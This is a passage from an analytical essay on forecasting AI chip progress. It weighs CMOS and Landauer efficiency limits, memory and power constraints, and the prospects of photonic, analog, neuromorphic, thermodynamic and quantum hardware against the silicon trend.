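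The often-quoted figure of 200 times compares the ceiling with an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues convert the 4-bit ceiling to 16-bit by assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

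Repeating the calculation for Rubin requires its power rating, which is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports, citing an unofficial source, that the rating rose from the 1.8 kW first announced to 2.3 kW. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) also gives 2.3 kW.

| Number format | Estimated ceiling (FLOP/J) | Rubin at 2.3 kW (FLOP/J) | Room left at 2.3 kW | Room left at 1.8 kW |
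|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170× | 130× |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150× | 120× |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310× | 240× |

Two generations after the H100, most of the room for improvement remains, partly because peak efficiency at 16 bits has improved slowly. At 2.3 kW, Rubin does only about 1.2 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, though about 2.7 times as many 8-bit operations.

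The assumption about how energy grows with number length matters as much as the choice of chip. If energy grew in proportion to length rather than its square, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times higher and Rubin would have about 680× left before reaching it. Rubin's speeds fit neither rule well, since halving the bits from 16 to 8 makes it 4.4 times faster but halving them again only doubles its speed.

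The energy ceiling will also limit price-performance, but not soon. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. At the same electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip at the 16-bit ceiling would do about 10²² operations per dollar of electricity. An H100 bought in 2025 could do about 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of purchase price if it ran at peak speed for four years. So unless electricity became cheaper, price-performance could rise at most about 2,000-fold above that level, even if future chips cost nothing.

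Total energy is an even looser limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips at the ceiling, using as much energy as the world used in 2021, could do about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

The ceiling above applies to CMOS as engineers now build it. A more general limit comes from the physics of erasing information. A memory cell holding an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Resetting it to zero leaves one possible state, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K). The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least

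E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is kT ln 2. At room temperature (300 K) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Ho and colleagues give the minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is far smaller than their other uncertainties.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, converts this into a limit on arithmetic. An 8-bit operation combines two 8-bit numbers into one, so it discards at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Present chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP/J, leaving room for about 6.5 OOMs of improvement. Using Rubin's 8-bit efficiency gives almost the same answer.

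The ten erasures are hard to justify for ordinary circuits. An AND gate takes in two bits and returns one, so it loses information each time it operates, and a multiplier contains many such gates. Ho and colleagues estimate 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. By their square rule, an 8-bit operation would need 120 to 12,000. If each switch used only the Landauer minimum, the limit would be between about 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, or 3.6 to 5.6 OOMs above Rubin. Transistors also need extra energy to keep thermal noise from flipping them, which lowers the limit by at least another OOM. Forethought presents its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but approaching it would require multipliers that erase almost no information in their intermediate steps.

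Ten erasures is not a strict minimum either. Multiplying two numbers doesn't require erasing them, and matrix multiplication uses each input in many operations. In principle, a machine could do a large matrix multiplication while erasing far less than one bit per operation.

In reversible computing, every step preserves enough information to be undone. For example, a gate might flip a third bit only when the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it erases nothing. A program built from such gates computes its answer, copies it to blank memory and then runs backwards to clear its working memory. Landauer's limit then applies only to what the machine finally erases.

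An ordinary transistor circuit turns its stored energy into heat at each switch whether or not it loses information, so avoiding erasure is not enough to save that energy. Adiabatic circuits recover most of it by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. In the simplest case, switching ten times more slowly cuts the loss to about a tenth, but the same output then requires more hardware. Ho and colleagues exclude these circuits from their ceiling because they are very hard to build in digital CMOS and would need substantial redesign. Reversible computing is a reason not to treat Landauer's limit as final, but it has little bearing on forecasts for the 2030s.

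### A slower trend through 2045

Physical limits could slow progress long before they stop it. Dean, whose hardware projections went into *AI 2027*, has since forecast chip progress through 2045, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) has not arrived by then. Computing speed per unit of chip area has grown 1.35× a year, which he attributes mostly to transistor density (about 1.25× a year) and less to chip design (about 1.1×). He expects density to grow 1.1× to 1.2× a year as manufacturers adopt more precise lithography, with occasional jumps from new methods of computing or manufacturing. Together, these would raise speed per unit of area by about 1.25× a year, down from 1.35×.

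His forecast for price-performance is higher, at about 1.4× a year, because he also expects each dollar to buy more chip area. He expects a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrinks, and further gains as manufacturing costs fall about 5% a year. Over ten years, price-performance would improve about half as much as it would at the measured rate.

The margin assumption is probably too generous for whole data centres. By one estimate, Nvidia's margin makes up only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so eliminating it would let each dollar buy about a third more computing, not four times as much. The density assumption's weakness is that past gains relied on growing research budgets, which chip sales increasingly fund. If spending on AI chips levelled off, density gains might slow too, much as Wright's law would predict.

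The industry's 2022 roadmap projected slower progress. According to Ho and colleagues, it projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. Even if the spacing in the other direction shrank by the same proportion, transistor density would rise just 1.6-fold in 15 years, or about 3% a year. Dean's rate therefore depends on gains from sources other than gate spacing, such as stacking transistors.

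His forecast of 1.25× a year would raise speed per unit of area about 70-fold between 2026 and 2045. To avoid overheating without better cooling, chips would need about the same gain in energy efficiency, which would use most of the 130× to 170× improvement still possible over Rubin at 16 bits. The forecast is just about compatible with the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency ceiling, but not with an estimate one standard deviation lower.

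Chip improvements can arrive in a form the forecaster didn't expect. In the earlier *Compute Forecast*, Dean predicted that Nvidia's Rubin would reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, with gains from a larger die (1.2×), a better process (1.7×) and other changes (1.1×). Nvidia now lists 4 × 10¹⁵, which is below his forecast. At 8 bits, however, Rubin reaches 1.75 × 10¹⁶, which is above the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ his forecast implies if halving the bits doubles the speed.

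### Memory and power as nearer constraints

Memory already costs more than the circuits that calculate. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The share for advanced logic dies stayed near 13%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's 63% share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the end of its range that shifts the share most.

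Much of the rise came from putting more memory in each chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB in the H200.

This weakens the link between better transistors and cheaper computing. Suppose a new process doubled the speed of the logic at no extra cost. If the memory stayed the same, the component cost of each operation would halve. If memory had to double as well, at the same price per gigabyte, the cost would fall only about 18%. Real workloads lie between these cases, so a forecast based on logic alone will tend to be too optimistic. In his slides, Hennessy expects memory to fall furthest behind the old Moore's law pace.

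Memory also restricts how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were HBM and advanced packaging, which joins memory to logic, and not logic dies. But its data explorer, *AI Chip Components*, describes all three as in tight supply since 2023. Logic supply may matter more later. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the most advanced production lines at Taiwan's TSMC in 2023 and could use up to about 40% by 2027. After that, he expected limits on logic to slow growth in chip production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year.

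Electricity is the other near-term constraint. The rated power of Nvidia's flagship chips rose from 400 W for the A100 to 700 W for the H100 and 1,200 W for the B200, according to MUFG, so part of each generation's extra speed came from using more power. Dean expected AI data centres worldwide to need 62 GW by the end of 2027, up from 15 GW two years earlier. If the electricity supply stopped growing, total computing power could grow only as fast as computing per watt. At OpenAI, for example, computing per watt has grown far more slowly than total computing power.

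Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Data centres can also still save some power outside the chip. According to MUFG, servers, storage and networking use a little over 60% of a typical data centre's power, and most of the rest goes to cooling. MUFG expects this equipment's share to pass 90% in sites built for Rubin's liquid cooling, a one-time gain that would provide about 1.4 times as much power for computing from the same supply.

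### What the ceilings imply for the next five years

A limit more than a hundred times above the efficiency of current chips is unlikely to constrain progress in the next five years. Even if energy efficiency improved by 49% a year, which is optimistic given its recent record at 16 bits, it would rise only about 7× in that time. Under the distribution from Ho and colleagues, there is only about a 3% chance that the CMOS ceiling is low enough to prevent that increase.

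Laboratory chips also show that silicon can use some of this room for improvement. Dally described a test chip that ran a language model at nearly 100 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, according to Nvidia's *Wide Horizons*. That is nearly 10¹⁴ operations per joule, more than six times Rubin's peak at 4 bits. A test chip doesn't have to meet all the demands of a commercial product, so this result doesn't mean Nvidia will soon sell chips this efficient.

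Performance on real workloads can improve even when peak efficiency doesn't. At 2.3 kW, Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is no better than the B200's. Yet Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report that a Rubin system running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar of the previous generation. They credit the gains to designing the system's parts closely together. The test covered one model on early engineering samples, and part of the gain may be hard to repeat, but it shows how far actual performance can differ from a forecast based on transistors.

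Earlier warnings about limits had a mixed record. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reviews its author's 2021 forecast and concedes that the forecast underrated the "SRAM wall", the near halt in shrinking the memory cells inside logic chips. But AI chips improved so quickly over the same period that the author could no longer tell how much smaller transistors had contributed.

The ceiling matters much more for the late 2030s. If 16-bit efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, a rate Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs over the previous 15 years, chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling in about 20 years. If efficiency grew 49% a year, they would reach it in about 13 years, or in about 9 if the ceiling were one standard deviation lower. Progress would probably slow before chips reached the ceiling, as each further gain became harder to engineer. A forecast that continues the 49% trend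 to 2040 must therefore assume that the CMOS ceiling is higher than the central estimate, that chips keep getting cheaper after their efficiency stops improving, or that computing has moved to a different kind of hardware.

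## The case that new kinds of hardware will break the trend

Forecasters who extend the measured trend or look for its physical limits assume that AI will keep running on silicon transistors. But the basic device in computers has changed several times, from relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits. Anyone who had extended the trend for vacuum tubes in 1950 would have badly underestimated the machines of 1970. By the same reasoning, a forecast based only on silicon GPUs will miss the next jump. Super-exponential curves depend on such a jump happening when the curve predicts it.

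This history supports the case less strongly than it seems to. The last of those changes came in the 1960s, and the later move to CMOS only replaced one kind of silicon transistor with another. Transistors had also existed for about a decade before they displaced tubes in computers, so a well-informed forecaster could have anticipated the change. Anything that replaces silicon in the 2030s has probably already appeared in a laboratory, and its current performance is evidence of how soon it could take over.

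A better argument is that AI needs little precision, which favors analog machines. An analog machine represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the brightness of a beam or the size of a current, and noise limits how exact that number can be. Each extra bit of precision halves the noise the machine can tolerate relative to its signal. When the noise comes from the random arrival of photons, halving it takes four times as much light. Going from 8 bits to 4 would therefore cut the light needed about 256-fold, while it would cut the energy used by a digital multiplier only about fourfold. *A New Kind of Computer*, a 2025 article by the head of the photonic chip company Lightmatter, makes much the same point, noting that AI has moved from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits and that the energy needed for photonic computing grows exponentially with precision. Analog computing has a better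 chance now than in the 1980s, provided that most of the energy goes to the multiplication itself.

### Computing with light

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and adding up the results. An electronic chip loses energy each time it does this because it has to charge and discharge tiny wires, and computing with light avoids that loss.

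Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, built a device that multiplies two numbers, a and b, by a simple trick. Electronics drive one branch of the device with a + b and the other with a − b. Each branch shifts the phase of its light by an amount proportional to the square of the signal. Detectors turn the two shifts into currents, and subtracting one current from the other leaves the product:

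(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

Several pairs of numbers can shift the phase of the same light one after another. The shifts add up, so a single reading gives the sum of the pairs' products. The prototype handles four pairs in each cell.

Optical hardware still uses energy to convert numbers between digital form and light. A converter turns each digital input into a voltage, a modulator encodes the voltage in the light, and a detector and a second converter turn the result back into digits. If the weights stay in place, a core with N rows and N columns does N² multiplications for N conversions in and N conversions out, or 2/N conversions per multiplication. A 16 × 16 core needs one conversion for every 8 multiplications, and a 1,000 × 1,000 core needs one for every 500. This fits the modeling described in the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), in which optics save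 energy mainly for large models that process many inputs together.

Transformers make this harder because attention, the step that relates the words of an input to one another, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. Neither matrix can stay fixed, so the converters have to handle much more data. Ning and colleagues project 9.5 trillion operations per joule for a scaled-up design with fixed weights, but only 4.6 trillion when both matrices change. Their prototype controlled its light with heat and accepted new numbers 12,500 times a second. Each cell therefore did about 100,000 operations a second, so the experiment tested accuracy and not speed.

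Lightmatter's own processor, which the company described in *Nature* in April 2025, is a much fuller test. It has four 128 × 128 photonic cores and does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power, as Physics World also reported. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, roughly 60% of an H100's peak 16-bit efficiency and half of Rubin's. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported that this processor and one from a rival, Lightelligence, could soon solve some problems faster and with less energy than conventional computers, but Lightmatter's figures don't yet show an energy saving. A table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review, lists 65.5 trillion operations a second *per watt*, which overstates the efficiency about 80-fold. The review's text gives the correct figures.

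The processor's accuracy is more impressive than its efficiency. Lightmatter got close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining the models, partly by giving each block of numbers a shared scale so that very small values aren't lost in the noise. The chip also amplifies the analog result before converting it, which preserves small differences that the converter would otherwise round away. This accuracy requires a lot of supporting electronics, including circuits that stabilize each of about a million optical components against temperature changes.

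The models were small. Lightmatter refers to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but the version in the review's table is BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million weights, roughly 40,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It classified film reviews with 83.2% accuracy. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. More recent experiments are similar in size. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a 16 × 16 core that ran the main matrix operations of BERT-mini, a four-layer model that sorts news articles, one small tile at a time. Training on the same chip was limited to XOR, a logic function with two inputs. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026), Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues put a photonic processor in a standard server rack and connected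 it to ordinary AI software, but the processor has only nine inputs and three outputs.

Companies say they have run larger tasks on their hardware. Q.ANT, a German photonics company, says it ran a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on its processor. In November 2026 it demonstrated a large language model running partly on its newest chip and partly on an AMD GPU, according to *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, a company press release on Photonics Online. The release omits the model's size and energy use, so the claim is hard to compare with published results.

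*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the nearest market for photonics companies is, for now, moving data between chips. Lightmatter, one such company, likewise describes connecting millions of chips as today's problem and photonic computing as a future prospect. Optical links between GPUs would help existing chips reach more of their peak speed. Photonics therefore seems more likely to prolong the silicon trend this decade than to replace silicon.

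### Analog memory and brain-inspired chips

Analog in-memory computing attacks a different cost, the energy and time spent moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. The cells sit at the crossings of a grid. Applying the inputs as voltages to the rows sends a current through each cell equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in each column add up:

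I_j = Σᵢ G_ij V_i

V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, and I_j is the current that leaves column j. The current through each cell is the product of its voltage and conductance, and these currents add up in the column, so the multiplication and addition happen where the weights are already stored.

The converters remain, and the memory cells have their own problems. Two cells set to the same value differ slightly, and their conductance drifts over time. Writing a cell is slow compared with reading it, and repeated writing wears it out. The cells therefore suit inference, which leaves the weights unchanged, much better than training, which changes them constantly in small steps. Low density is another obstacle. In 2023, IBM ran a speech-transcription network with about 45 million weights on five analog chips, one of the largest published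 tests of this technology. At that density, a model the size of GPT-3 would need around 19,000 chips.

Neuromorphic chips are partly modelled on the brain. Their artificial neurons send a brief signal, or spike, only when their internal state crosses a threshold, so an inactive neuron uses little energy. The chips also keep memory close to each group of neurons to reduce communication. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites estimates that the brain's grey matter uses about 1.7 W for communication and only about 0.05 W for computation.

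Katti and colleagues compare several of these chips with the H100. The table adds the photonic results and Nvidia's newer Rubin.

| Chip | Kind | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Photonic, 16-bit | 0.8 | Measured |
| Ning and colleagues' design | Photonic | 4.6 to 9.5 | Projection |
| IBM HERMES | Analog in-memory | 2.5 (high precision), 9.8 (low precision) | Research chip |
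| SpiNNaker2 | Digital neuromorphic | 6.4 | Published specification |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital neuromorphic | 15 | Published specification |
| Nvidia H100 | GPU, 8-bit | 5.7 | Peak, counting skipped zeros |
| Nvidia Rubin | GPU, 8-bit and 4-bit | 7.6 and 15 | Peak at 2.3 kW |

The comparison is rough, since the chips use different kinds of operations and the GPU power figures include the power used by a large external memory. But it shows how quickly an advantage can disappear. Loihi 2, announced in 2021, beats the H100 more than twofold but only equals Rubin at 4 bits.

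Katti and colleagues argue that silicon has little room left to improve, and estimate that CMOS needs at least around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ J). Rubin already uses less than that, about 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. They cite Ho and colleagues among their sources for this minimum, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate is much lower, at about 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. The 100-femtojoule figure makes replacing silicon look far more urgent than it is.

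Katti and colleagues describe demonstrations such as a Loihi chip that steered an insect-sized drone and a SpiNNaker system that recognized routes through vegetation. In one larger attempt in 2025, researchers adapted a language model for Loihi 2 with 370 million weights, which is still tiny by frontier standards. They reported preliminary figures of up to three times the speed and half the energy of a conventional language model on a small GPU. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to serve robots and sensors first. They think data centres are unlikely to install them beside Nvidia's GPUs soon, because the software and the large-scale hardware aren't ready. Most of these chips also run models already trained on GPUs, so they would do little to speed up training.

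### Thermodynamic and quantum computers

Thermodynamic computers use noise instead of suppressing it. Some AI methods need large quantities of random numbers, and a digital chip spends energy generating them. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (Coles, Szczepanski and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting a noisy physical system produce the randomness directly. This could be useful for image generators that start from random noise and for methods that estimate how uncertain a model's predictions are.

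Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, built a circuit board that works this way. It has eight electrical oscillators, each connected to all the others through adjustable capacitors. Noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and once the circuit settles into equilibrium, the pattern of fluctuations depends on the capacitors:

covariance of the voltages = kT × C⁻¹

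C is the matrix of capacitances, T is the effective temperature set by the noise, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The covariance measures how much each voltage varies and how much they vary together. To invert a matrix A, the experimenters set the capacitors so that C = kT × A, wait for equilibrium, record many voltage samples and calculate their covariance. The result is an estimate of A⁻¹, obtained without the usual steps of matrix inversion.

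Melanson and colleagues used this board to invert a 4 × 4 matrix, draw samples from eight-dimensional bell curves and help a neural network estimate its own uncertainty. The experiment provides little evidence about energy savings, because a digital chip supplied the noise. Scaling up is also difficult, because eight fully connected cells need 28 connections and a thousand would need almost 500,000. The machine must also wait between readings, since samples taken too close together are nearly identical. Normal Computing, the company behind the board, has since designed a silicon chip. But the method could change the cost of frontier models only if it became useful for ordinary matrix multiplication or if AI came to rely much more on sampling.

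Noise is a much more serious problem for quantum computers. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a program arranges for wrong answers to cancel and right ones to reinforce. For certain problems, this takes far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. But noise can destroy this advantage. Coles and colleagues point to results in which noise makes the number of steps grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Correcting the errors requires many physical quantum bits for each reliable one. Loading a large training set into a quantum computer can also take long enough to cancel any speedup.

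Most published experiments using quantum computers for AI have been small classification tasks, and an ordinary computer often did much of the computation. Nobody has yet shown that a quantum computer can provide a practical speedup for training a language model. Quantum computers may still affect AI risk through chemistry or code-breaking, but they're unlikely to suddenly increase the compute available to AI systems.

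### A worked example

Neurophos, a startup in Texas, makes the boldest projection for a photonic chip. Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, reports that the company expects 470 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, on 1 to 2 kW. Dividing speed by power gives the energy efficiency:

4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2,000 W ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule

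4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1,000 W = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule

This would be 16 to 31 times Rubin's peak efficiency at 4 bits. Silicon would need about seven to nine years to improve that much at 49% a year. But the projection is still only a twentieth to a tenth of the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, and only about 2 to 5 times better than the silicon test chip Nvidia has already run. A chip that met the target would deliver these gains sooner without exceeding what silicon might eventually do.

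There are reasons to doubt Neurophos's target. Lightmatter's 128 × 128 core covers about 350 mm², while Neurophos plans to fit a 1,000 × 1,000 core into 25 mm², which would put about 850 times as many elements in the same area. Neurophos says its light modulators are 10,000 times smaller than standard ones. One such core running at the planned 56 GHz would do about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Reaching the full projection would therefore take about four cores, but Jacobs describes only one on each first-generation die. Neurophos is still building a proof-of-concept chip.

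Memory would limit the chip even if everything else worked. Peddie, in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*, gives its planned memory bandwidth as 20 terabytes a second, slightly below what Nvidia lists for Rubin. To run at full speed, the chip would have to do about 23,500 operations for every byte it reads. A language model writing text for one user does only 4 operations per byte, because it uses each 4-bit weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition. The chip would therefore write no faster than Rubin for a single user. To keep the optical core busy, it would have to process nearly 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time it read the weights. That is possible when a model reads a long prompt, because it can process all the tokens together. Neurophos is aiming at this job and expects its chips to work alongside GPUs.

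Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole workload. If a new device speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an optical chip makes 60% of a job's work a hundred times faster. That part now takes 0.6% of the job's original time, and the other 40% takes as long as before, so the whole job runs about 2.5 times faster. An infinitely fast chip would barely improve on that. If the chip could speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the job would run about 9 times faster, and with 99%, about 50 times faster. In a forecast, the share of work that a new chip can take over therefore matters more than its peak speed.

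The same formula works for energy. Lightmatter says that moving data in AI uses at least as much energy as calculation does. If the two were equal, calculation that used no energy would only halve the total. Lightmatter argues that carbon-nanotube transistors, a competing technology, can offer at most a twofold benefit because wires consume about half the energy, and the same reasoning applies equally to photonic multipliers.

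Amdahl's law can underestimate the benefit of new hardware over a longer period, because it assumes a fixed mix of work. If matrix multiplication took almost no time, researchers would look for models that used more of it.

### From demonstration to large-scale use

Even a working device takes time to matter. The table gives dates for four technologies that became important for AI hardware and three that stalled.

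| Technology | Early demonstration | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for neural networks | 2004, a small network | 2012, a GPU-trained network won the main image-recognition contest |
| Google's TPU | 2013, design began | 2015, in use in Google's data centres |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986, first printed patterns | 2019, volume production of advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2013, first chips | 2016, in Nvidia's P100 |
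| Josephson-junction computers | 1960s, first switches | 1983, IBM ended its program |
| 3D XPoint memory | 2015, announcement by Intel and Micron | 2022, Intel closed the business |
| Optical computing | 1985, a 32-neuron network | No commercial computer by the end of the 1990s |

The four successes took 8, 2, 33 and 3 years, with a median of about five and a half. But the median depends heavily on the start dates chosen. The TPU is built around a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, a design that computer scientists described in 1978. AMD began work on high-bandwidth memory around 2008. Counting from these earlier dates, the four cases took 8, 37, 33 and 8 years, and the median rises to about 20.

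The choice makes a large difference for photonics. Researchers used an optical chip to recognize spoken vowels in 2017, and Lightmatter published its much larger processor in 2025. Adding five and a half years to the second date gives 2030 or 2031, while adding twenty to the first gives 2037. The later date seems more realistic, because the technologies with short delays, such as Google's TPU, could use existing factories and needed few changes to the rest of the computer. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints chip patterns with very short-wavelength light, needed new light sources, mirrors and materials, which is closer to what a photonic or analog computer industry would require.

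The failures also show that, to succeed, a new device has to beat the silicon on sale when it arrives. Josephson junctions are superconducting switches that were much faster than the transistors of their time, but they needed extreme cooling, and IBM struggled to build memory to go with them. Silicon kept improving while IBM worked on them. 3D XPoint was faster than flash storage and cheaper than DRAM when Intel and Micron announced it, but it never sold in large enough numbers to keep its costs down. Optical computing had both problems. At 49% a year, silicon's price-performance improves about sevenfold in five years, which would shrink a new device's tenfold lead to 1.4-fold, and after six years the lead would be gone.

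The sample can't provide the probability that a given technology will succeed, because people remember the winners and the most famous failures, and nobody has a full list of the laboratory devices that failed. None of the four successes replaced the silicon transistor, so they show how fast computing adopts improvements to silicon and are only indirect evidence about replacements. The sample can support the weaker conclusion that a technology needing new factories and new software is unlikely to go from a small demonstration to a large share of the market in under ten years.

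Planned production volumes support this conclusion. Neurophos doesn't expect to ship before 2028, and then only thousands of chips, according to Jacobs. If it sold 5,000 and they performed as the company projects, they would equal about 600,000 H100s by Total Processing Performance. That is around 4% of the AI computing power sold in 2025, and only about 0.2% of what would be sold in 2028 if sales kept growing 2.5× a year. So a forecast for 2030 can leave out non-silicon computing with little loss of accuracy. A forecast for 2040 should include a possible jump from such hardware as a separate scenario with its own probability, but shouldn't assume it in the central estimate.

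### The hardware lottery

Software adds to the delay. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but they became dominant only after GPUs, designed for video games, turned out to be good at matrix multiplication. Coles and colleagues likewise call the arrival of this hardware a "fluke".

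The lottery continues with each generation of chips. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year plan by thirty researchers from universities and chip companies, observes that researchers design algorithms around older systems while engineers optimize future chips for current workloads. AI methods change within months but chips take years to develop, so a radically different chip may be finished after the models it was meant for are no longer used. The plan's target is a thousandfold gain in efficiency within a decade, or about a doubling every year. Chen, Cong and colleagues expect most of this gain to come from designing chips and algorithms together and putting memory closer to computation, with new substrates as only one part of the plan. The target isn't a forecast, but it suggests that much of the possible gain doesn't depend on giving up silicon.

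A new kind of hardware starts at a disadvantage because buyers will want it to run Transformers, which became popular partly because they run so well on GPUs. Attention, for example, requires multiplying two changing matrices, which is routine for a GPU but halves the projected efficiency of Ning and colleagues' photonic design. Neuromorphic chips are at a greater disadvantage. Spiking networks are hard to train, and few large commercial tasks make natural use of spikes, according to Katti and colleagues.

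Developers can respond by changing the model. Q.ANT's November demonstration replaced one of the language model's attention layers with a Fourier transform. This operation breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, and an optical component can do it in a single pass. Google researchers tried a similar change on ordinary chips in 2021. Their model reached 92% to 97% of BERT's accuracy on a standard set of language tests and trained 80% faster on GPUs. Developers still chose attention for their most capable models, presumably because the lost accuracy mattered more to them than the speed. Some of them might choose differently if Fourier transforms took almost no time or energy on optical chips and attention still took a lot.

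New hardware could make existing evidence about AI risk less useful, because nearly all the evidence about dangerous AI behaviour comes from neural networks trained on digital chips, and most of the recent evidence from Transformers. If a developer moved an existing Transformer to a photonic chip, it would be nearly the same model with some added noise, and most test results should still apply after a check. But a model designed around spikes or physical sampling might learn different things from the same data and fail in different ways, and tools for inspecting the inner workings of Transformers might not work on it. Training compute would also become a worse guide to ability, since there is no obvious way to count the FLOP in a circuit that settles into equilibrium.

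Some analog systems could tie a model to one machine. Melanson and colleagues mention "mortal computation", a proposal in which software and hardware are inseparable because each model learns to use the quirks of its own device. Such a model would be hard to steal or copy, which would remove one way that cheap hardware increases risk. But a safety test on one device would be weaker evidence about the next, and each copy would have to be trained and tested separately.

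## The case for forecasting each chip architecture separately

A trend in chip performance can break without any change of substrate. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the processor designers John Hennessy and David Patterson pointed out in 2018 that general-purpose processors were speeding up only 3% a year, down from 52% a year in the 1980s. Anyone who extended the 3% trend would have missed the later gains in AI hardware, because AI was already moving to other designs. Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, even though it was an ordinary CMOS chip.

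Some researchers think forecasters could now make the same mistake with GPUs. They propose a separate forecast for each chip architecture, meaning the arrangement of a chip's arithmetic units, its memory and the connections between them. They argue that a single curve for all architectures would hide the most important changes, because workloads rarely reach peak FLOP/s, operations on different architectures aren't equivalent, and each architecture has its own bottleneck.

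### What peak speed leaves out

*Transformative AI and Compute* warned in 2021 that chip data sheets give peak speeds. Well-tuned workloads typically reach 35% to 50% of the peak, and poorly tuned ones as little as 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for training Llama 3.1 405B.

Raising utilization from 35% to 50% yields 43% more computation from the same chips, almost as much as the 49% that price-performance improves in a year. A forecast based on peak speed would miss this gain. The gain can't continue for long, though, because a chip that runs at 40% of its peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from higher utilization, which equals a little over two years of improvement in price-performance.

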